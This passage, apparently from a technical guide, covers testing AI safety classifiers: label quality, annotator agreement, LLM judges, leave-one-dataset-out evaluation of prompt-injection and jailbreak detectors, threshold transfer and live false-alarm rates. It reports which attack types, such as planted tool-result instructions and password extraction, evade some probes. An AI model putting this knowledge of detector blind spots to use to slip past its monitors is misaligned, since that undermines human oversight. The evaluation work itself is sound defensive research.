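| ToxicChat | The request | Toxic or not, with jailbreak attempts marked separately | Harmless |
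| BeaverTails | The answer | 14 categories of harm | Harmless if the answer links to the official recovery page, probably harmful if it explains how to steal the new password |

If the account belongs to the ex, a classifier that flags the request is correct under the company's policy but is scored as wrong on two of these datasets.

Some disputed verdicts, however, are wrong even under the developer's own policy. *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier for Taiwan, examines 21 false positives from Qwen3Guard and finds that 18 concerned politics. One prompt asked the model to speak as Taiwan's president and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine and its implications for relations with China. The Taiwanese labelling process treated this as ordinary civic discussion. Qwen3Guard's written policy on political topics covers only the deliberate creation or spread of false information,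 so the prompt is safe under that policy too.

Using labels for requests to grade verdicts on answers can also ruin a test. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which language models debate whether an answer breaks a written policy. The paper compares 21 methods on a ToxicChat sample, and none had an F1 above 0.58, though several exceeded 0.9 on XSTest. A likely reason is that ToxicChat labels the request rather than the answer. If a user sends something toxic and the model refuses, the answer is safe but the example is still labeled toxic. When every method does badly on one dataset, the tester should check the labels first.

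### Relabelling the data

The company should start by writing down how its policy applies to hard cases. Annotators need to know whether it allows questions about lost passwords, security homework and attacks on the user's own server. They also need to know whether they are labelling the request or the answer.

Next, the company compares each dataset's categories with the policy. Hate and self-harm fall outside its rule on break-ins, so it drops items that are harmful only for those reasons. A category such as "non-violent illegal acts" includes hacking but also theft and drug production, so someone has to read and relabel its items. The company also has to check the items labeled harmless. OpenAI Moderation has no category for hacking, so any hacking requests in it would be labeled harmless, and a classifier that correctly flagged them would appear to raise false alarms.

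The company should publish how many items it dropped and why, since dropping all the hard ones would raise the score.

Automated checks can help find labels that need review. Suleymanov and colleagues dispute a "safe" label on an answer that recommends cinnamon and raw eggs for diabetes, citing a rule against false information. That objection seems right, but they also cite a rule against bypassing safeguards, and the question contains no attempt to do so. A person should therefore read the cited rule before changing a label.

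At least two annotators should label each item without seeing the original label, the classifier's verdict or each other's answers. A third person then settles disagreements and adds each ruling to the policy as an example, and the annotators recheck earlier items of the same kind. At this stage, a team would catch labels like the one on Young's late-refund request. The company should keep any cases the policy still doesn't settle and report recall with and without them. For example, if the classifier catches 80 of 85 clearly harmful items and 6 of 15 disputed ones, its recall is 94% without the disputed items and 86% if they all count as harmful.

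### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement can look impressive when most items are harmless. In this invented example, two annotators label the same 100 prompts.

| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: harmful** | 8 | 4 |
| **First annotator: harmless** | 4 | 84 |

They agree on 92% of the prompts. But each labels 12% harmful, so even if they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 78.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

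κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.62. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The modest value is consistent with the table, where the annotators agreed on only 8 of the 16 prompts that at least one of them labelled harmful.

Kappa can mislead as well, because it depends on how common each label is. Suleymanov and colleagues had three annotators label answers to several kinds of jailbreak, and reported Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators. On one kind, the annotators were unanimous on 92% of answers but kappa was only 0.53. On another, they were unanimous on 83% and kappa was 0.77. For these figures to hold, about 94% of the labels in the first group must have been the same, compared with about half in the second. When nearly every label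 is the same, a few disagreements reduce kappa sharply. A test report should therefore include the full table of counts, so that readers can calculate either measure.

Low agreement among annotators also limits how finely a dataset can rank classifiers. *RSafe* reports 74% agreement among the 12 Aegis annotators. At that level, a classifier's lead of one or two points could easily come from the labelling.

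### What wrong labels do to recall

Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless items and 50 harmful ones, and the annotators wrongly label 2% of the harmless items harmful. The group labelled harmful then has 70 items, 20 of which are harmless. A classifier that catches 45 of the 50 truly harmful items has a true recall of 90%. If it also correctly passes the 20 mislabelled items, its measured recall is 45/70, or 64%, and a perfect classifier's would be 50/70, or 71%.

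The damage is so large because harmful items are scarce. With 1,000 harmful items, the same 20 mistakes would reduce a recall of 90% to 88%. In general,

measured recall = (*H* × *r* + *M* × *f*) / (*H* + *M*),

where *H* is the number of truly harmful items, *r* is the true recall, *M* is the number of harmless items labelled harmful, and *f* is the share of those that the classifier flags.

The last term can raise the score of a classifier with bad judgement. Annotators are most likely to mislabel harmless items that contain alarming words. A classifier that reacts to the same words might flag half of the 20, which would raise its measured recall to 55/70, or 79%. That is 15 points higher than the measured recall of the classifier that got all 20 right.

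Public datasets are small enough for labelling errors to matter. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) lists 2,491 harmless and 362 harmful prompts in the ToxicChat test set. If annotators had mislabelled 2% of the truly harmless prompts and made no other mistakes, about 51 of the 362 harmful labels would be wrong, and a classifier that made no errors would have a measured recall of 86%. On the OpenAI Moderation dataset, with 1,158 harmless and 522 harmful prompts, it would be 95%.

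This kind of error is easy to repair. In the example, annotators only have to recheck the 70 items labelled harmful. Rechecking only the items on which the classifier and the label disagree would bias the result, because every correction would improve the classifier's score and nobody would look at the items that both got wrong. Harmful items mislabelled as harmless are harder to find, and require the same kind of sampling as rare harms in live traffic.

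### Using language models as labellers

Labelling thousands of items by hand is slow, so many researchers use a language model as the judge. These judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and six annotators labelled violations in 90 model responses, and kappa was 0.71 between the judge and humans and 0.76 between humans. *Chain of Risk* (2026) found that agreement between judges and humans matched or exceeded agreement between humans on 80 samples. Both checks are small, and average agreement doesn't show in which direction the judges err.

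The direction of a judge's errors varies a lot. For *SARSteer* (2025), annotators checked a judge's labels on 500 responses. The judge called 43 safe responses unsafe and only 3 unsafe responses safe. All 43 were refusals that went on to discuss the dangerous topic, for example by explaining how to prevent harm. Kappa is 0.81, but it doesn't show which way the errors lean. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that a judge's labels differed from human ones on 13.6% of items, mostly because the judge labelled harmless text as hate.

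*UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, found the opposite problem in several judges. One, Fanar, missed violations 14 or 20 times as often as it raised false alarms, depending on the prompt. Giving it examples reduced the ratio to about five to one. A tester therefore can't reuse a correction from another study, and has to compare the chosen judge's verdicts, using the exact prompt, with human labels on the new data.

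Even that comparison may not reveal the most serious problem, where the judge and the classifier fail on the same items. Suppose 100 items are truly harmful, the classifier catches 80 of them, and the judge wrongly labels 15 of the 100 harmless. If the judge's errors are spread evenly, 12 fall among the items the classifier caught and 3 among those it missed. Measured recall is then 68/85, or 80%, which is correct. If all 15 fall among the classifier's 20 misses, measured recall is 80/85, or 94%. The judge agrees with human annotators equally often in both cases, so kappa is the same.

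Shared errors are most likely when the two models have a common origin. The Qwen team labelled much of Qwen3Guard's training data by a vote among Qwen models, so another Qwen model would be a risky judge for testing it. But a related judge can be stricter than an unrelated one. The team trained a chat model using Qwen3Guard's verdicts as part of the reward. With the model's reasoning mode off, a large Qwen judge rated 86.5% of its answers safe and the unrelated WildGuard classifier rated 98.1% safe, so the choice of judge alone changed the result by about 12 points.

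The best protection is to have people label a random sample of the items that both the judge and the classifier called safe, because any violations that both missed will be among those items. The tester should also count the items that the judge refuses to label. In *UDHRBench*, one judge's built-in safety filter refused a disproportionate number of the cases containing violations, and leaving those out would remove some of the most important test items.

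### Starting from the policy

Researchers can write new items for a known policy instead of relabelling old data. *Poly-Guard* collected more than 150 real policies from eight domains, including social media, finance and law, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules. Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that broke a given rule, and small edits turned these into harmless versions. Each label therefore comes from the instruction given to the writing model, and is wrong if the model didn't follow it. Anyone who uses the data should have people check a sample against the rules.

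Across 19 classifiers, average precision on the social media items was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479. *Poly-Guard* finds this gap across domains and interprets it as a tendency to accept misses in order to avoid false alarms. But about half the items are harmful, so these averages imply that the classifiers also flagged roughly 20% of the harmless ones. That is too many to call them cautious about false alarms, even on items designed to be difficult. The gap also depends on the share of harmful items in the dataset. If only 2% were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 5%, far below recall.

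Some of the misses also come from differences in policy. OpenAI's text moderation service had a recall of zero on finance and law. It was designed to flag hate and violence, so it would probably miss insider trading even if it did that job well. A bank should still choose a different service, but the result is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's service detects hate.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) proposed training on one policy and testing on others. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, then tested whether image classifiers can follow a change of policy. They paired each of 265 images with several policies to make 2,000 test cases. For example, a policy for medical education might allow a nude image that a family app would block. Their Policy Shift Score uses pairs of cases with the same image but different correct verdicts, and gives credit only if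 the classifier gets both right.

A classifier that guessed at random would get both verdicts in a pair right a quarter of the time and score about 25. GuardReasoner-VL-3B scored 3.2 and Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6, so they must have given the same verdict under both policies in most pairs. GuardReasoner's F1 was 59.2, which is lower than the roughly 67 it would have got by blocking everything, since about half the correct verdicts were "block".

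Song and colleagues' 7B classifier, trained on such pairs, scored 72.1. Its accuracy was 86% on the kinds of policy it had trained on and 70% on new kinds, so training on changing policies doesn't guarantee that a classifier will apply a new one correctly. The test covers only still images, with policies written mainly in English.

Their labelling method would also be useful for text. Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it contained a real weapon or a medical setting. A majority vote settled each answer, and fixed rules converted the answers into a verdict for each policy. Human reviewers judged 95% of the resulting cases acceptable. The hypothetical company could use the same method to record whether a user wants access to an account, who owns it and whether the owner has agreed. If version 4 of its policy allowed authorised security tests, the company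 could change one rule and recompute the labels without having annotators reread every conversation.

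## Testing on whole datasets kept out of training

A developer who has collected several datasets and corrected their labels must then decide which items to train on and which to keep for testing. The usual method is to pool everything and split the pool at random. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the pool into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. No test item is in the training data, but every dataset has items on both sides of the split, so a classifier can get a high score by learning which dataset an item came from.

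### How the dataset gives away the label

Fomin combined 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts, to train and test probes for malicious prompts. He merged two nearly identical datasets, leaving 17, of which six are entirely malicious, five are entirely harmless and six are mixed. One harmless dataset consists of office emails from the company Enron. Mosscap, one of the malicious datasets, consists of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, all with the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). A classifier that recognises this system prompt can catch everything in Mosscap without learning what an extraction attempt looks like. It may then miss the same attempts in an app with different instructions.

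The dataset sizes show how much this shortcut could inflate scores (the calculation is not Fomin's). Suppose a rule ignores each prompt's text, scores the prompt by the share of malicious items in its source dataset, and flags it if that share is above half. This rule would be right on 90% of the prompts and have an AUC of 0.97. A classifier could therefore reach the same AUC on a random split of this benchmark without having learned anything about attacks.

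Datasets are also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a simple model to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, using a language model's activations, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when he first converted the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a model that re-expresses them as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. A safety classifier could therefore use the dataset as a shortcut, but these results don't prove that it does.

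### Leaving one dataset out

Leave-one-dataset-out testing, or LODO, removes the shortcut by keeping each test dataset entirely out of training. The developer sets aside dataset *i*, trains a classifier on all the others, and measures its performance on *i*. The developer then puts *i* back, sets aside the next dataset, and trains a new classifier from scratch. With *K* datasets, this produces *K* classifiers and *K* results:

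LODO score for dataset *i* = metric(classifier trained on every dataset except *i*, tested on dataset *i*).

The metric, such as recall or accuracy, has to suit the dataset. A dataset of only malicious examples can give only recall, and one of only harmless examples can give only a false-positive rate.

The method comes from research on domain generalisation, which means training a model on several domains, such as scans from several hospitals, so that it works in a new one. Fomin credits it to the *WILDS* benchmark and to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021). His own contribution was to treat each dataset of prompts as a domain and measure how much the results change.

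If a developer tries several settings and keeps the one with the best LODO score, the held-out datasets have influenced the classifier. Fomin chose which layer of the language model to read partly by LODO score, so his LODO figures may be slightly too high. A stricter method is to choose the settings by running LODO within the training datasets only. With 17 datasets, this requires training 136 classifiers for every setting tried, one for each possible pair of datasets left out. That is feasible for a probe that trains in minutes but probably not for a fine-tuned language model.

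A customer usually can't run LODO, because it requires retraining the classifier, and can only test the finished product on external datasets. Whether a dataset counts as held out then depends on what the product was trained on. In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Meta evaluated its PromptGuard classifier on datasets unlike its training data, but left out competitors because it had selected the data to be new to PromptGuard specifically. Fomin compares his probe with ready-made classifiers. PromptGuard 2 caught 100% of the password-extraction prompts and his probe caught 79%, but he had kept those prompts out of his own training data and had no control over Meta's.

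### What Fomin found

Fomin trained probes on the activations of four language models and compared the two methods.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row imply a gap of about 16.9 points.) The Llama probe's AUC was still 0.997 on the official test sets that came with six of the datasets, because those test items came from the same sources as the training data.

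The gap varies widely between datasets. On a mixed dataset called jayavibhav, the Llama probe's accuracy was 94.5% when it had trained on other items from that dataset and 69.1% when it had not. On another, SafeGuard, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. One-sided datasets don't explain the gap, because the average difference in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five mixed datasets, leaving out one that is 95% malicious.

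Results for a single dataset also depend heavily on the language model. InjecAgent is a set of malicious instructions planted in tool results. When it was held out of training, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of the instructions and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

Each LODO figure in the table combines the held-out prompts from every dataset into one AUC. A different classifier scored each dataset, so the combined AUC compares harmful prompts scored by one classifier with harmless prompts scored by another. If one classifier gives higher scores overall, the combined AUC falls even if each classifier ranks its own prompts well. The AUCs within single mixed datasets are easier to interpret and ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

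Fomin warns that LODO can be too pessimistic about deployment because the classifier a company ships has trained on all the datasets. If Mosscap is the main source of password attacks, holding it out leaves the classifier few or none to train on, and the shipped version should do better. He also warns that LODO can be too optimistic if the datasets resemble each other more than they resemble live traffic. He found that 10.5% of his prompts, all harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, so the held-out harmless datasets weren't completely new to the classifier. LODO also doesn't test robustness to adaptive attackers.

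### Seven attempts to close the gap

If dataset shortcuts cause the gap, reducing the classifier's reliance on them should narrow it. Fomin tried seven methods of doing this, six on Llama and one on Gemma.

| Method | Change in LODO accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Penalise features that let a second model identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
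| Give items from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with milder weights | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmful and harmless items | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Set 22 suspected shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to closing the gap. Removing 16 directions gives the most informative result, because removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points. The information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack, so deleting one damages the other. The effects on single datasets were large, with accuracy rising by 21 points on LLMail, a set of instructions planted in emails, and falling by 34 on InjecAgent.

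To find suspected shortcuts, Fomin left out each dataset in turn and called a feature a shortcut if the classifier's weight on it fell by more than half when any one dataset was missing. By this definition, 14 of the 50 most important Llama features were shortcuts, though other reasonable cutoffs give counts from 7 to 28. Removing all 14 changed AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information, so he doesn't claim that these features cause the gap. He also acknowledges that he didn't tune the seven methods exhaustively. Developers can use LODO to measure the problem, but this study doesn't provide a way to fix it.

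### Predicting recall on a seventh dataset

A customer wants to know how well the classifier will detect attacks from a source that nobody has tested yet. The most direct evidence comes from the Llama probe's LODO results on the six entirely malicious datasets, at a threshold of 0.5.

| Held-out dataset | Content | Prompts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Plain harmful requests | 520 | 90.8% |
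| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 400 | 42.8% |
| InjecAgent | Instructions planted in tool results | 1,054 | 98.9% |
| LLMail | Instructions planted in emails | 9,998 | 71.4% |
| Mosscap | Password extraction | 10,114 | 79.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 1,034 | 55.8% |

The rest of this subsection uses these figures for calculations that Fomin does not do. Pooling all 23,120 prompts gives a recall of 75.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 74.8% to 76.0%. This narrow interval applies only to more prompts from the same six datasets in the same proportions.

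For a new dataset, the relevant variation is between datasets. The mean of the six recalls is 73.2% and their standard deviation, *s*, is 21.2 points. If *k* is the number of datasets, a 95% prediction interval for the next one is

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*),

where *t* is 2.57 for six datasets. This gives 73.2 ± 58.8, or from about 14% to the ceiling of 100%. The classifier might catch nearly everything in the seventh dataset or miss most of it.

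Adding prompts to the six datasets would barely change this. HarmBench is the smallest, and the classifier's recall on it is already measured to within 5 points. Sampling error within the datasets accounts for less than 1% of the variance between them. Adding datasets would help more, and with 20 datasets and the same spread, the lower end would rise from 14% to 28%. But even with an unlimited number of datasets, the lower end would rise only to 32%, because the remaining width reflects real differences in how well the classifier does on different sources. To narrow the range further, the developer has to improve the classifier on the sources where it does badly.

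The interval depends on two doubtful assumptions. One is that recall across datasets roughly follows a normal, bell-shaped distribution. This can't be quite right, because the formula gives an upper end of 132% and recall can't exceed 100%. Doing the same calculation on log-odds, which keeps the result between 0% and 100%, gives an interval of about 4% to 99.8%. The lower end is therefore very uncertain, but both intervals are too wide to support a useful guarantee.

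The other assumption is that the datasets are a random draw from all the sources the classifier's inputs might come from. Nobody has a list of those sources to draw from. Fomin used public datasets and chose them to cover different kinds of attack, so a seventh dataset of plain harmful requests would probably be more like AdvBench or HarmBench than like Mosscap. Attackers may also avoid anything that looks like a public dataset.

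A rougher calculation doesn't assume a bell curve, only that nothing sets the new dataset apart from the six already tested. The new dataset's recall is then equally likely to rank anywhere among the seven, so there is a 1 in 7 chance that it will be the lowest, below 42.8%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 19 tested datasets. A test report based on six should give all six recalls and shouldn't present their average as a guarantee for the next source.

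### Deciding what to hold out together

LODO can still overstate a classifier's robustness if a dataset closely related to the test dataset stays in training. Fomin therefore merged Mosscap with a smaller dataset called Gandalf, which has the same system prompt and goal. He also tried holding out whole categories of attack. When he held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, so training on each had been helping the classifier with the other. Holding out all the jailbreak datasets, or all those with planted instructions, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point.

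Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a larger effect. They tested a probe on 11 datasets, seven about safety and four about compliance with regulations or professional codes. Its average AUC was 0.849 when they built it from the dataset they tested it on, and 0.728 when they held that dataset out. When they built it from compliance data alone, its AUC on the safety datasets was 0.552. When they built it from safety data alone, its AUC on the compliance datasets was 0.476, which is no better than guessing. A company that tests on one of these two kinds of data should therefore not claim that its results hold for the other.

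Shared material within a dataset causes the same problem. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, studied probes for requests that combine text with a photograph. One benchmark, MSSBench, pairs each photograph with several requests. Splitting it by request text left 58.5% of the items sharing a photograph with an item in a different part of the split. A probe's recall was 88.0% on that split, but 29.9% when Zhang and colleagues kept all copies of a photograph in the same part. The first split leaked so much that looking up the image file's length in bytes was enough to recover every label in the test set.

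The developer should group items by whatever they share before splitting them into training and test sets. Text items might share a jailbreak template, a system prompt or a conversation, or be versions of the same request. Two datasets that share a source belong in the same group even if they have different names.

### Cues that every dataset shares

LODO exposes cues that work in one dataset and fail in the next, but not cues that work in all of them. If every dataset in the collection uses alarming words for harmful requests and mild ones for harmless requests, a classifier that reacts only to how alarming the words are will do well on each held-out dataset.

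Sadhu and colleagues had this problem on their 11 held-out datasets, where a model that only counts words had the same average AUC as their probe, 0.728. They then wrote a test in which neither the rule nor the scenario is enough to determine the answer by itself. In one example, the first rule lets a bank apply simplified checks to dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the second rule swaps the limits. The account holds $2,500, and is retail in one scenario and institutional in the other. Each rule allows simplified checks in one scenario but not in the other, so a classifier has to combine the rule and the scenario to get all four cases right.

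They made 200 such sets. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard had AUCs of 0.50 and 0.52, as expected, since neither receives the rule. But a 4-billion-parameter classifier designed to follow a supplied policy reached only 0.535. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on 40 of the sets, which shows that the task is solvable. LODO would not have revealed this weakness, because classifying the examples in its datasets rarely requires the rule. A developer who claims that a classifier follows a written policy should add matched cases like these to the test.

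### Thresholds that don't transfer

A classifier can have a high AUC on a new dataset and still be useless at its existing threshold. F1 reveals this, because it depends on the verdicts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A classifier with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18.

Sadhu and colleagues tested several safety classifiers on a set of regulatory cases, half of them violations. They measured F1 at each classifier's own threshold, then reset the threshold using ten labelled pairs of cases, and then using all their calibration data.

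| Classifier | AUC | F1, own threshold | F1, reset with ten pairs | F1, reset with all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.908 | 0.158 | 0.766 | 0.804 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.875 | 0.124 | 0.691 | 0.715 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.749 | 0.265 | 0.542 | 0.580 |

Qwen3Guard is the clearest case of a threshold that didn't suit the new data. Its AUC was above 0.9, so it usually scored violations higher than compliant cases, but at its own threshold it caught only a small fraction of the violations. That threshold was set for things like hate and weapons, and nearly all the scores fell below it. Resetting it recovered most of the lost performance without retraining.

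Recalibration raised Llama Guard's F1 from 0.265 to 0.580, still below the 0.667 it would get by flagging every case, since half the cases are violations. Its threshold was wrong, but its ranking of cases was also too weak for a better threshold to help much.

A tester needs to distinguish these two problems because only the first is easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues found both. They set thresholds on MSSBench so that their probes flagged 5% of harmless items, but on another benchmark the probes flagged 55% to 80% of harmless items. Resetting the thresholds on harmless items from the new benchmark brought the rate back to about 5%, but recall was then 6% to 14%. Even the best threshold, chosen using the test labels, gave at most 15%. The probes no longer reliably ranked harmful items above harmless ones (AUC was between 0.48 and 0.67), so they needed new training data.

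Fomin found that the threshold with the best F1 varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between held-out datasets. Part of the variation comes from differences in how much of each dataset is malicious. Two datasets had a best threshold of 0.01. One is 95% malicious, so flagging nearly everything maximises F1. The other is only 37% malicious, so it is better evidence that the classifier's scores had shifted.

A strict threshold doesn't necessarily prevent false alarms on new data. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of text-similarity guardrails for agents, the chosen thresholds gave no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. With new request templates and source formats, they gave 15 false alarms in 192 for one model and 69 for the other. The threshold for the first model had also reduced true detections from 11 of 19 to 1. Both the templates and the formats changed,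 so the results don't show which caused the false alarms.

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026), medical imaging researchers used a simple procedure to check whether a new threshold would help on a new dataset. They chose the threshold that maximised recall minus the false-positive rate on a random 10% of the images, then compared it with the old one on the other 90%. They repeated the random split 200 times so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky sample. A tester of safety classifiers could do the same and report the results for both thresholds. The old threshold's result shows what a customer would get on the first day, and the new one's shows what the customer could get after labelling some data.

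The sample of harmless items has to be large enough for the target false-positive rate. If the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among *n* harmless items, a new harmless item from the same source will exceed it with a probability of about 1/(*n* + 1). Ten items give an expected false-positive rate of 9%, and a 1% target requires at least 99. The ten pairs in the compliance study were enough to improve F1 on balanced data, but they would be too few to set a threshold for a company's traffic that is almost all harmless.

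### When another dataset helps

Adding more items from the same sources soon helps very little. When Sadhu and colleagues built their probe from 20 pairs in total, its average AUC on held-out datasets was 0.615. With ten pairs from each training dataset, or about 100 in all, it was 0.707. Using the whole training pool, more than ten times as much data, raised it only to 0.728.

Adding new sources to the training data can help a lot or not at all. With only safety data in training, the same probe had an AUC of 0.784 on OmniCompliance, a dataset of regulatory cases. Adding three datasets of professional advice on finance, law and medicine left it almost unchanged, at 0.783. When the finance dataset was the test set, adding the law and medicine datasets and OmniCompliance raised AUC from 0.294 to 0.737. All three professional datasets come from one benchmark, TRIDENT, so the probe may have learned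 their shared format. The word-counting model reached 0.836 on the same held-out finance data, which makes that explanation more likely.

Rewriting old cases in new formats can also add variety to a dataset. The training data for *UniGuard* consists of 1,000 cases from public datasets, rewritten as prompts, answers, conversations, and records of one or several agents at work. After training on these, the classifier's average F1 on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats was 45 points higher than its base model's. The training method changed too, so the new formats may not account for the whole gain. In a LODO test, all versions of a case would have to be either in the training data or in the held-out data.

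Adding a dataset to training can even make a classifier worse on another dataset. Fomin's probe did 9.9 points better on LLMail when he removed the two other datasets of planted instructions from training. A developer should therefore run LODO with and without a candidate dataset and compare the results on each of the other datasets.

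## Measuring false alarms on live traffic

Testing on live traffic shows how often a classifier will interrupt a company's own users, which held-out datasets can't show. The work is manageable because reviewers only have to read the cases the classifier flags. But a bad classifier could block thousands of people before anyone notices, so companies should test in stages.

### From stored traffic to full release

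*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a typical order for releasing a system that could do damage. Offline tests and replays of recorded situations come first, followed by shadow mode and then a limited release. Full release comes only after staff have tested the monitoring and the rollback procedure. The table adapts this order to the hypothetical company, which has a chat app in English, Spanish and Polish and allows at most 2% false positives.

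| Stage | What the classifier does | What the company records | What stops the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Scores stored conversations | Scores, verdicts, version, threshold and reviewers' labels for flagged cases | More than 2% false positives |
| Shadow deployment | Scores live conversations but blocks nothing | The same, plus delays, crashes and missing verdicts | The same limit, or verdicts missing for more than 1 conversation in 1,000 |
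| Small release | Blocks for 1% of users | The same, plus complaints, reworded requests and abandoned conversations | The same limits, or many more abandoned conversations than among other users |
| Full release | Blocks for everyone | The same, every month | Any of these problems leads the company to restore the old version |

Replay is quick, and the company can try several thresholds on the same conversations. Shadow deployment means running the classifier on live traffic and recording its verdicts without acting on them. It reveals faults that a replay can't, such as a classifier that times out on long conversations.

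Both methods can give the wrong rate in two ways. First, a flagged conversation continues when a real block might have ended it, so the classifier may flag it several more times. The company should therefore count conversations with at least one flag as well as individual flags. Second, if an older classifier is already blocking requests and the new one receives only what the old one passes, the new one's flag rate will be too low.

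Only the small release shows how people react to being blocked. The company should assign users to it at random and compare them with users who still have the old system. This comparison needs about 47,000 queries in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the block rate from 0.05% to 0.1%, and more if a few users account for most of the blocks.

Restoring an old version has to be quick. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents in production, recommends storing each version as a configuration change that colleagues review, separate from the software that runs it. A team can then change or restore a rule or threshold without releasing new software.

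### Anthropic's two measurements

Anthropic has published figures for two generations of its classifiers. In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.6 points, assuming the same answers went through the systems with and without the classifiers, and the classifiers only added refusals.

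Anthropic's announcement of the system described this increase as not statistically significant. That can be true if the refusal rates with and without classifiers are treated as two independent measurements. But if both measurements used the same model answers, the classifiers must have caused the 19 extra refusals. If the model wrote new answers for each run, some of the 19 could come from variation in its own refusals. The result doesn't show that the increase is zero in either case, and the upper end of the interval corresponds to about 6,000 extra refusals per million conversations.

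The 0.38-point figure also comes from a different version than the one outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking. That prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so a developer who quotes one version's resistance to attack alongside the other's false alarms is describing a system that nobody has tested.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the next generation of the system in shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Its first stage, a probe, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. For every million queries, the probe would send about 55,000 to the larger classifier, and the system would refuse 500.

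Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this an 87% drop from the original system. The arithmetic is right, but the two measurements differ in several ways.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures | Increase in refusals over the model alone | Share of traffic the system would refuse |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
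| Policy | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Model behind the classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Traffic | 5,000 sampled conversations | One month of live traffic |

The change in unit alone could account for much of the drop. If a conversation had five queries on average, and the classifier flagged queries independently, a rate of 0.38% per conversation would be only about 0.08% per query. But the policies also differed, and a comparison under the same policy might have shown a larger drop. Sharma and colleagues mention a version with a broader policy, covering all four kinds of weapon, that refused about 1.74% of traffic.

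Cunningham and colleagues also report a fairer comparison, against their own implementation of the older design. That implementation refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system's 0.050% is about 32% lower. Two intermediate designs refused even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The comparison still isn't controlled, because each rate comes from the first week after that system's deployment, so the traffic differed. (Elsewhere in the paper, they attribute the newest system's figure to its month in shadow deployment.) A controlled comparison would run both systems in shadow on the same queries and count the cases that only one of them flags.

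### From flags to false alarms

A flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, and it includes correct flags. To turn it into a false-positive rate, somebody has to review the flagged cases:

false-positive rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − base rate).

Suppose a classifier flags 500 of a million queries, and reviewers read a random 200 of those. They judge 130 harmless and 40 harmful, and can't decide about the other 30. Between 65% and 80% of the flags are false alarms, depending on the undecided cases. If harmful queries are rare, the false-positive rate is about 0.033% to 0.040%, before allowing for sampling error.

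Anthropic describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the proportion of all queries refused. When few queries are harmful, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, so 0.05% is a reasonable upper limit on false alarms. It isn't a measured false-positive rate, which could be anywhere from zero to about 0.05%.

The flag rate doesn't show how many harmful queries the classifier misses. The million queries could contain 100 harmful ones or 10,000, and the classifier could still flag 500. A classifier that had stopped working and flagged nothing would have a flag rate of zero, which would look excellent. Estimating recall requires labels for queries that the classifier didn't flag.

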